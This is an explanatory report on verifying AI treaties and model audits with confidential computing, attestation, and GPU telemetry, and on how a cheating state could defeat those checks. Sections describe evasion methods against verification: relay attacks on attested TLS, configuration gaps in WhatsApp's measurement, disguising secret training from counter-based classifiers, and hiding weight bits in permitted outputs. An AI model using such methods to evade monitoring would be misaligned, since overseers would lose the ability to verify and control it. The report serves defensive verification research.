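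The trial also released more than a score, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's replies and judged them by hand. Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, do not publish the test results or any measurement of speed. Their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from NVIDIA. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did, as in the 2024 pilot.

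Other institutions are now interested in similar arrangements. In March, NIST announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). In August, a service opened on Google's cloud for testing medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, 2026).

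### A prototype that connects tests to deployment

An audit result is useful to the public only if the model they use is the one that was audited. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links the two. An auditor and a model provider load their encrypted files into a TEE, which runs the audit and publishes a signed result with hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. When the provider later serves users from another TEE, that TEE starts the model only if its hash matches the audited one. Each user receives a signed record that links the prompt, the reply, the model and the audit result, which they could show to a regulator if the model behaved badly.

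The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on four CPU cores of an Amazon server. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of cores without a TEE and 202 on a GPU. The TEE therefore reduced speed by about a tenth, and most of the slowdown came from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the price of the CPU without a TEE. At the paper's prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 with the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, the protected version cost about 48 times as much. A GPU with confidential computing would avoid most of the slowdown and added cost, and Asad and Grunseid's measurements on Blackwell suggest that the remaining overhead could be a few per cent.

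To fit the model into limited memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed its weights to four bits each. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Their protocol can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that auditors can test the compressed version instead of the original. But the compressed model may not behave the same way, and a difference of 7.5 percentage points seems too large to ignore in a safety test.

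The paper also suggests running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the manufacturer it trusts. Two rival states might like this, but it makes secrets harder to keep, because every additional TEE holds a copy of the weights and the test questions, and an attacker needs to break only one.

### Attested deployment

With attested deployment, the rules for using a model are part of the software that the chip measures. The prover supplies a serving program with the approved filters, access rules and logging. The verifier reads this program in advance and approves its measurement. Users send their prompts over an encrypted connection. The replies leave the CVM encrypted, along with a log that records how much computing each request used but not what the user wrote.

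Gloria Z describes how this could enforce rules without mass surveillance. A filter inside the CVM would examine every prompt and send suspicious ones to a second protected system, which would decide how to handle them under its own published rules. For age limits, an outside service could confirm that a user is old enough without telling the model's operator who the user is. An auditor could request attestations from all of a company's servers without seeing any conversations. Citizens could also use the method to check how their government uses AI.

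The verifier can conclude from a valid attestation that every request to that CVM passes through the approved filters. The attestation does not show whether the filters catch what they should, so the verifier has to test them. It also does not cover what the prover runs elsewhere, even in a second CVM on the same machine.

A commercial version of the basic mechanism exists. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a language-model service inside a CVM and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A verifier could use such a list almost unchanged. But any software update changes the measurement, so the prover would need new approval each time, and AI companies update their serving software often.

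### What companies have built for their own customers

The best evidence that this technology works at scale comes from services that companies sell as private. In June 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the service there runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Apple and Google also wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

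Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists 28 problems with the system, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protection. It also describes how Meta fixed the notable ones. Google had its own service, Private AI Compute, reviewed by NCC Group (2025), whose ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. Their review covered Google's architecture and software but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform underneath. It therefore offers little evidence about the hardware protection, the part a foreign verifier would most want examined.

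These services show that companies can run confidential computing for large numbers of users and keep out a curious administrator or a hacker who has broken into the host software. The companies running them were also willing to pay outsiders to look for mistakes.

Gloria Z argues that this demand will produce much of what AI verification needs. A user's phone has to verify that a private AI service is running the right software, and it checks the attestation much as an auditor would. Companies that want to sell such services also have to spread large models over several protected chips and let outsiders examine their software without revealing trade secrets. If they solve these problems for commercial reasons, governments could add their checks to existing equipment instead of forcing unprofitable equipment on some of the world's richest companies. Apple and Google's open-source host software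 supports the argument, because outsiders can inspect it rather than take it on trust. AI developers also want to protect their own property. Anthropic says one of its main reasons for researching confidential inference is to secure its model weights against increasingly capable attackers.

Commercial demand is weaker for the protection that an agreement between rivals would need most. Gloria Z acknowledges that the products are designed against a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners, whereas a treaty has to withstand a state that holds the chips and may influence their manufacture. Few customers would pay more, or accept a slower chip, for protection against such a state. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws rarely offer more than $100,000,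 even for critical hardware flaws. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

Customers also have no reason to pay for evidence about undeclared computing. A WhatsApp user wants to know that Meta cannot read a message, and does not care what Meta's other servers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and found that those most necessary for treaties, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take about four more years before enough chips had them. Governments that want to rely on these mechanisms will probably have to fund the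 work themselves, years before an agreement takes effect.

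## What does a valid attestation leave unproven?

Suppose the hardware works perfectly, so nobody can read a chip's protected memory or steal its signing keys. The verifier in the example receives a valid attestation from one of the prover's servers and knows that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash. However, the software may not do what the verifier expects, and the machine at the other end of the connection may not be the one that signed. The attestation also does not cover the prover's other chips.

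### From a hash to a program that someone has read

The hash in an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. A program that deletes users' prompts and one that sends them to an intelligence service can both produce valid attestations. Gloria Z contrasts AI verification with the usual cloud case, in which customers attest software they wrote themselves and only need to know that nobody has altered it. The verifier is checking software that someone else wrote, so it also has to find out what the software does.

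The verifier can read the source code to learn what the software does, but the chip hashes the machine code that a compiler makes from the source. The prover could show the verifier one program and compile another. A reproducible build lets the verifier check for this, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The verifier can build the software, calculate the measurement and compare it with the attested one. Ordinary builds often differ slightly each time, for example because the tools insert the date or a folder name. The hashes then differ too, and the verifier cannot tell from them whether the prover compiled a different program.

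Software changes often, so the verifier also needs a trustworthy list of approved measurements. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, an essay on the blog Unmitigated Risk (2026), gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a good example. Apple publishes every production build in a transparency log, a record that outsiders can inspect, and its devices send data only to servers whose measurements appear there. If Apple ran a special build to spy on one user, it would have to list that build in the log, or the user's phone would not send it data.

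This is unusual. Since the mid-2000s, many business computers have had a security chip that records hashes of the software they start, but nobody built a system for distributing the correct values at scale, so the records were of little use to outsiders. According to the essay, few vendors publish such values even now. The essay also cites the 2025 IDC survey on confidential computing adoption, in which 84% of organisations named checking attestations as a top challenge.

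Reviewers of source code miss mistakes, and a flaw that the prover planted deliberately can look like a mistake. Nobody can review a model's weights by reading them, so the verifier has to rely on testing the model.

### What WhatsApp's measurement left out

Even a careful review fails if the measurement omits something that changes how the software behaves. The best public examples come from Trail of Bits' 12-week audit of WhatsApp's private AI service before its launch. The report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists eight serious problems, four findings of medium severity, four of low severity and twelve that are informational.

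One serious problem was that the system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken the measurement. Someone inside Meta could have used these files to make the approved software load extra code, which might then have recorded every message. The attestation would have stayed valid, and the attack would have needed no special equipment. Meta now restricts which characters the settings in these files may contain and rejects settings it knows to be dangerous.

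The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A CVM gets these tables from the untrusted hypervisor. A malicious hypervisor could have listed fake devices, and the operating system would have given them access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new startup program that verifies signatures on the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement.

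In two other cases, the fault was in how the attestation was checked. WhatsApp's app trusted the firmware version stated in the attestation, but old firmware with a known flaw could have misreported its version. The app now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD and rejects any version below a minimum. The attestation also contained no random number from the user's phone, so the app could not tell a new attestation from an old one. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys, then impersonated the service from anywhere, indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from each connection.

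Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It explained why it chose to leave the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Producing builds that outsiders could fully reproduce was still a challenge in April 2026, so outsiders had no complete way to match the measured software to source code they had read.

Trail of Bits sees these as implementation mistakes, not flaws in TEEs, and expects other systems to repeat them. This is reassuring for a company that hires auditors and wants to fix what they find, but a prover that intends to cheat would look for the same gaps and not report them. The verifier would therefore need to test what happens when the hypervisor or another component misbehaves. Trail of Bits says such tests would have caught many of the WhatsApp problems.

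Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs cloud software inside CVMs, is another case besides WhatsApp. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in the policies Contrast generates. These policies are supposed to detect whether someone has replaced an approved program, but they missed some replacements.

Even a complete measurement describes only what the chip loaded. It stays the same if a program later downloads a new component or an attacker exploits a bug while the program is running. The verifier can reduce this risk by approving only software that runs from a read-only disk, has no administrator login and must restart to accept any change, but it cannot rule out unknown bugs.

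### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

The verifier and the prover's server would normally encrypt their messages with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends exchange random numbers and public keys to agree on a secret key for the rest of the session. Many confidential computing products use "attested TLS", which adds an attestation to the handshake.

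A valid attestation could still come from a machine other than the one presenting it. In a relay attack, an intermediary obtains a real attestation from an honest machine and presents it as its own. The verifier then sends its data to a machine it has never checked. To prevent this, the attestation must contain something that ties it to the encrypted connection.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of making this link. None of the seven prevented relay.

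| What the attestation contained | Who used it |
|---|---|
| Random number from the client's TLS handshake | Meta, after the audit |
| Separate random number for the attestation | No product named |
| A value computed early in the handshake | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation number and early value | No product named |
| Attestation number and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, and Meta's later specification |
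| Attestation number, early value and public key | A draft internet standard |

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) attributes the flaw to timing. The server produces its attestation before the key that will encrypt the session's data exists, so the attestation cannot include that key. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but Sardar and colleagues also think that attestation during the handshake may never provide a strong enough link by itself.

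However, the seven methods fail under different conditions. Sardar (2026) explains that a random number alone offers no protection, because an intermediary can pass it on to an honest machine. A prover that runs the network is well placed to do this. A public key offers protection as long as the matching private key stays inside the TEE. This protection fails if the private key leaks through a bug or if someone outside the TEE supplied the key.

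Some news coverage left out this qualification. The researchers' work led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public register of security flaws. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI, and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker would first have to extract the temporary private key, through physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a relay against the stronger methods works only if a key leaks. Sardar and colleagues stress that physical access is not always necessary, since faulty software or poor random numbers can also expose a key.

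In the running example, the CVM sends a nonce and a newly generated public key, which is the sixth method in the table. With perfect hardware, this method should work, provided that the approved software creates the private key inside the CVM and never releases it. The verifier can check this by reading the software's source code. But the whole link depends on that one private key. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) also identifies it as the weak point.

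The vendors responded at different speeds. The researchers made their first disclosure in October 2025 and informed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, in January 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable code in July, and one affected IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* discusses the weakness openly. In August the company disclosed two more critical flaws, one of which let its software accept attestations whose linking field was empty. In September another vendor, Privasys, stopped using attestation during the handshake.

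Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's service and Contrast vulnerable that month. Edgeless Systems appears to have since addressed the problem, as OffSeq's notice on CVE-2026-100835 (2026) lists only versions of Contrast older than 1.16.0 as vulnerable. The random number Meta added after the audit restored freshness but could not stop a relay. Trail of Bits had recommended a stronger link, based on the whole handshake. Sardar points out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that Trail of Bits did not find the relay attacks itself.

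The researchers' preferred remedy is to attest after the handshake, when the session key exists. An IETF draft describes such a method, which Sardar and colleagues are still analysing formally. Van Lare recommends checking each TEE before any session begins and sending a secret only to those that pass. The two ends then use that secret to set up their connection, so a machine that never passed cannot connect. This approach avoids the timing problem, but it also fails if the secret leaks.

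Other researchers have tried to keep attestation within the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the attestation to a public value that the server generates for that connection alone, and relies on the approved operating system to confirm that the value came from inside the CVM. Sardar and colleagues would probably consider this insufficient, because they argue that the link must include a secret that both ends share. *PRA-TLS* (2026) encrypts the verifier's random number with a key that only one machine can derive, so decryption fails if an attacker forwards the request to another machine.

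Over a secure link, the verifier can confirm that it is talking to a genuine TEE, but not where that TEE is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) notes that attested TLS was built to check a server's software, not its location. If the verifier wants to check a particular rack, the prover could connect the verifier to an honest server in another building, and that server would pass every test. The verifier therefore needs a list of the chips that belong in the rack, and participants in the IETF discussion have asked where it would get one. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. *TEE Anchor* proposes proof of which organisation holds a machine, but this helps only if the verifier trusts that organisation, which in this case is the prover. Inspectors could record each chip's identity when the prover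 installs it, but attestations forged with stolen keys would defeat this check too.

### Secrets in the permitted output

Approved software has to send output from the TEE, and that output can contain a secret. In a confidential evaluation, the verifier's scoring program can read the model's replies and perhaps its weights. If the program reports a score with many decimal places, it could hide part of the weights in the last few digits. The prover's reviewers might catch this in the source code, but limiting the output's size protects the prover even if they don't.

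An output of *n* bits can reveal at most *n* bits of a secret, and *k* such outputs at most *k* × *n*. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it can reveal a little under 7 bits. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each has 8 trillion bits, so copying it out through such scores would take more than a trillion tests. But many encryption keys are only 256 bits long, so 39 scores could reveal one completely. The limit therefore protects weights very well but short secrets poorly. The two sides also have to agree on how many tests the verifier may run.

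A public chat service needs much larger outputs. If the model chooses each token from about 131,000 possibilities, a token can carry up to 17 bits, so a 2,000-token reply can carry about 4 kilobytes. A million such replies a day could carry at most 4.25 gigabytes, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of weights in about eight months. This ceiling is theoretical because the replies would be gibberish, and a program that had to keep them readable could hide far less.

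Gloria Z suggests a physical limit, because a network cable can carry only so much data per second whatever the software does. Copying a terabyte takes at least 93 days at one megabit per second, but only a little over two hours at one gigabit. The slower connection could just about carry a million plain-text replies a day. A service with a thousand times as many users would need the faster one, which would do little to protect the weights. Neither speed would protect users' prompts, which are short. Message timing can also carry information even when size is limited, so the software should send its results at fixed times and in a fixed length.

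### The chips that sent no attestation

Suppose the prover has 10,000 GPUs, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. It runs the approved software on 9,900 of them and sends the verifier a valid attestation for each. It uses the other 100, or 1%, to train a banned model in secret. Those 100 GPUs together perform 10^17 operations per second, so they complete 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

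A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so the hidden GPUs could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. GPUs rarely reach their peak speed, and at 40% of it the run would take about 290 days. The number of hidden operations grows with the size of the prover's fleet. If the prover had a million GPUs and hid 1% of them, those GPUs could perform 10^26 operations in the same 116 days at peak speed. A US executive order required developers to report training runs at that level until its repeal in January 2025.

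Compute accounting tries to find the missing 1% by subtraction:

unexplained computing = (number of chips × operations per second × time) − declared computing

But honest work also leaves a large remainder. A training run that uses 40% of the chips' peak speed leaves 60% unexplained, most of it time spent waiting for data. The prover could attribute the capacity used by hidden work to inefficiency. To catch this, the verifier must know how efficiently the declared work could have run, to within about one percentage point. Baker and colleagues list this estimate as an open research problem. The verifier must also check that the declared work took place, for instance by re-running samples of it.

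### Reading the GPU's own counters

A more direct approach is to measure what each GPU is doing. NVIDIA GPUs have built-in counters that data centres use for routine monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these once a second. The nine counters track how busy the processor and memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the CPU. None of them exposes weights or data, and reading them does not measurably slow the GPU.

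The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours, and trained a classifier to recognise training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. Training is hard to disguise completely because its backward pass, which adjusts the weights, takes about twice as many operations as producing an output.

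Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the GPU down or mixing training with permitted work. They tested each family on a classifier that had not been trained on it, as would happen if a prover invented a new trick. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it fell below 90% for five families and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. It was lowest when someone who had studied the classifier diluted a light form of fine-tuning with other work.

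In a data centre where 9,900 GPUs serve users and 100 train in secret, a single check with these error rates would flag about 303 serving GPUs and 99 training ones, so about three alarms in four would be false. Repeating the check would help only if the errors fell on different GPUs each time, but a permitted workload that resembles training would probably set off the alarm every time. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust the threshold, but reducing false alarms means missing more training. The classifier also can't tell permitted training from banned training, so it suits GPUs that the prover has declared for serving only.

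A bigger weakness is that the prover's software reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a hardware mechanism stops the owner from falsifying them, but current GPUs have no such mechanism. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that no improvement to the classifier would let it detect false readings. Approved software in a CVM could read the counters accurately and sign the results, but the prover would do its secret training outside any such CVM.

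*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels* therefore proposes a probe that belongs to the verifier and measures the current flowing into the GPU. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a coil that senses the current from outside the chip. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover idle time, serving and training. A model learned what permitted work looks like from the idle and serving recordings alone, and flagged whatever didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise.

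The monitor's model learns what is normal from a recording of permitted work, but the prover supplies that work. If the prover secretly runs training during the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. It can later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that might reveal the problem. The verifier would have to establish by some other means that the prover did only permitted work during the first recording.

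### Keeping the GPU busy, or its memory full

Another approach is to give the GPU a task that it can't finish on time if it is doing something else. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) presents four such tests. It assumes that the prover may have modified both the server and the GPU, so none of the tests relies on attestation.

Three of them measure computing speed. The verifier sends a puzzle with a new random number and times the answer. One puzzle makes the GPU search for an input with an unusual hash, another makes it perform a long series of steps that it cannot do in parallel, and the third makes it multiply large matrices, which is the main work of AI models. The verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a few random vectors and compares the results, which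 takes roughly 2,000 times less work for matrices of the size used here. When a language model was running on the same GPU, the answers took longer, and larger models caused longer delays. But these tests use a lot of power if they run continuously, and they slow down permitted work.

The fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The verifier fills most of it with incompressible random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the prover has moved the data to the CPU's memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a much slower link. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of random data, this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to notice over a network. A 72-billion-parameter model did not fit in the remaining memory, and the verifier could detect it from the late answers.

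This test uses little power and barely slows other work, but the random data fills three quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A GPU serving a large model would not have that much memory free. The test is therefore most useful for GPUs that the prover claims are idle, and it could show that they are not holding a large model.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a cheat, and they left the choice of thresholds to future work. The groups of response times in their charts look well separated, but the experiments did not include attempts at evasion like Rahman and Tajdari's disguises. They also designed a fingerprint, based on small rounding differences, that shows which model of GPU produced an answer but cannot distinguish one H100 from another. The verifier could challenge all 10,000 GPUs at once so that none was free to answer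 for another, but an undeclared spare H100 could still answer for one that was training.

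## Which attackers must verification withstand, and which were the products built for?

No chip is perfectly secure, and how much its flaws matter depends on who is looking for them. Chip makers built confidential computing for companies that rent servers and worry about the server owner's software and staff. In the running example, a government that may want to break an agreement owns the machines, and a rival government that may want to steal secrets relies on them.

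### What the chip makers promise

In *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should make it no longer "economically or logically viable" for a machine's owner to get at the data inside. The Consortium does not aim for absolute security, and it adds that some attackers, such as nation states, may weigh the costs differently.

The consortium expects a TEE to withstand attacks from the host's software, including its operating system, hypervisor and startup firmware. It also expects a TEE to withstand "basic physical attacks", such as plugging a hostile device into an existing port or monitoring a bus, the wiring that carries data between chips. It excludes denial of service, tampering during manufacture, and attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware, such as scraping a chip open. The consortium calls attacks that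 alter memory or restore old data "grey areas", which only some vendors cover.

AMD excludes more attacks. Its white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020) treats the hypervisor, the startup firmware, device drivers and other virtual machines as "fully untrusted", meaning they may all be malicious and working together. But AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, which it describes as very complex and requiring significant local access and resources. It also excludes several side channels that attackers can exploit with software alone, and it repeated this position in its advisory on *TDXRay*, a tool for tracing the memory that a CVM uses.

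In October 2025 researchers disclosed that they had extracted secret keys by recording the traffic between a processor and its memory with an interposer, a small device placed between the two. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the device costs under $1,000 to build. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that "physical vector attacks are out of scope" and that it planned no mitigation. It cited the threat table in its 2020 paper, but that table mentions tampering with a live bus and not reading its traffic.

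Intel (2025) had already taken a similar position on two earlier interposers, saying that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical capabilities and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel kept that position after the newer attack, in *TEE.fail* (2025). It advises that anyone relying on a server "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

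NVIDIA's goal is more ambitious. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should be unable to "leak data or code", and they exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. But DDR is the server's ordinary memory, and NVIDIA leaves its encryption to the CPU maker. Stopping DDR interposers from leaking data or code therefore depends on Intel and AMD, which both say they do not offer that protection.

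A vendor may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope, but customers cannot count on this. AMD's notice *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware updates released in December 2025 for one such flaw, which required physical access.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The consortium's definition of a TEE partly supports him, because it lists the infrastructure owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the people a TEE may have to keep out. But the consortium's more recent *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) says that confidential computing doesn't stop all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's own security. Some sellers have been less careful. RAND's guide to the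 subject repeats a claim by Vaultody, a firm that stores digital assets, that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI doubts that the products fully meet even the commercial goal. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that they are not secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks", but still recommends them as an extra layer of defence. At the time, none of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. ANSSI tells customers who fear a targeted attack by their cloud provider to find a provider they trust, or to use their own hardware and guard it.

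*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) points out that customers have to trust the company that houses the servers, because CVMs do not protect against physical attacks, yet an attestation doesn't identify that company.

### When the owner is a rival state

The verifier cannot follow ANSSI's advice because it needs to check the prover's own data centre. Knowing who operates the server would not help either, since the operator is the prover, which the verifier distrusts.

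| | Cloud operator that turns hostile | Prover that breaks the agreement | Verifier that steals secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Controls the host's software, with limited access to the hardware | Owns the chips and the building, and may compel its own chip makers | Supplies test programs, monitoring devices and inspectors |
| Money | Less than the stolen data is worth | A state budget | A state budget |
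| Time | Mainly while the customer's program is running | Years, with identical machines to practise on | As long as the agreement lasts |
| Goal | Read or alter a customer's data | Do banned work behind evidence that looks valid | Copy weights, code or user data unnoticed |

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a worst case in which the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the rules secretly, and the verifier wants to use the inspection system to take the prover's weights, code and training data.

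A hostile cloud operator wants a customer's data, but the prover probably owns the weights already. It needs the key that signs attestations, so that it can forge them. Such keys are short, so the prover could steal one with an attack that copies only a small amount of data.

The prover can also buy the same model of server, install it somewhere the verifier doesn't know about, and practise until the attack works reliably. AMD's remark that bus attacks take a lot of local access and resources is reasonable for a cloud company, where a technician tampering with a server would attract attention, but it is much less reassuring when the company itself is the attacker.

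A government might also order a chip maker to help. Cankaya thinks a treaty party is unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and so would not rely on TEEs alone.

The verifier's equipment creates a risk for the prover. Before the agreement, the prover could keep its rival out of the building, but afterwards it has to admit the rival's devices or programs, and possibly its staff. Cankaya argues that the inspection system must not make the data centre less secure than it was before. That standard would be hard to meet for secrets small enough to remember. A later RAND report points out that the techniques behind AI progress are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

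### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and uses five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe the protection needed against each.

| Attacker | Approximate upper limit of the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
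| OC3: cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: ordinary operations by leading cyber organisations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable state cyber organisations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

The boundaries between kinds of attacker are thresholds on a continuum, based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, then averaged their estimates of how easily each kind of attacker could carry out each of 38 types of attack. The figure of 38 comes from a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report. Budget alone is a poor guide to an attacker's ability. The interposer's parts cost no more than RAND's budget for an amateur, but specialists designed it.

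RAND's categories describe outsiders and insiders trying to steal a company's weights. A verifier that wants the prover's weights fits this description well. A cheating prover already controls the building and the hardware, an advantage that even an OC5 thief would have to work for.

For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, but attaches conditions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists them:

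- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and stays there.
- Reviewers have audited the code in advance, confirmed that it does not leak the weights, and signed it.

A developer could meet the last two conditions with careful engineering. It has little control over the first, because Intel and AMD exclude the relevant physical attacks from their threat models. An AI company could try to compensate by protecting its own servers with guards, cameras and locked cages, but a verifier could do this only if the prover let it help guard the building.

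No AI developer appears to have claimed publicly that it meets SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says there is no public statement of where the companies stand, and offers only a personal estimate. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, describes SL5 as a level that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable organisations, so even a developer that met it could not promise to stop an OC5 attack.

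In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. According to SecurityWeek, RAND also thought some of the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years to deploy. The approved model in the example serves the public, so it would need some outside connection.

### Cheating without being caught

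If every part of a verification system had to meet SL5, two rival states could hardly begin verification. Cankaya replies that a treaty party that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement has to cheat without being caught even once, while an ordinary hacker can try again after a failed attack.

Cankaya takes this idea from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. They studied protocols that do not make cheating impossible but guarantee that the honest parties will catch it with at least a certain probability. In Cankaya's version, cheating doesn't pay if

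probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose that being caught would cost the prover ten times what it could gain, perhaps because the other state would impose sanctions and restart its own banned projects. A detection probability above 10% would then be enough. The secret training run on 100 GPUs described earlier would take 116 days. If the verifier had an independent 1% chance of discovering it each day, the chance of catching it at some point would be

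1 − 0.99<sup>116</sup> ≈ 69%

Weak checks can therefore deter a long violation if the verifier repeats them and they do not all fail together, which is a much easier standard to meet than SL5.

But independence is a strong assumption. If the prover has extracted a signing key and practised using it, the same forgery will probably pass every day. If the prover is 95% sure that its method defeats all the checks, the chance of detection is at most 5%, however often the verifier looks, and cheating is worth the risk. Cankaya proposes using several unrelated kinds of check, so that the prover has to defeat all of them at once and also make the verifier's monitors produce plausible results. This is a good argument for adding confidential computing to other evidence, but a much weaker one for relying on attestation alone.

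Ambiguous faults weaken deterrence further. A hash mismatch may come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. A verifier that checked 10,000 GPUs once a day for 116 days would make 1.16 million checks and, at one innocent fault per 100,000 checks, would face about 12 false alarms. Treating each of them as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them would let the prover pass off cheating as a fault. If the verifier could prove intent in only one in ten detected cases, the effective probability in the example would fall from 69% to about 7%, which is again too low to deter cheating.

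Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal. The two states would also agree on a procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until both sides know whether the cause was error or malice. Such a procedure seems difficult to design, since an innocent prover may have good reasons to refuse the later steps. Cankaya lists the problem among the paper's open questions and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

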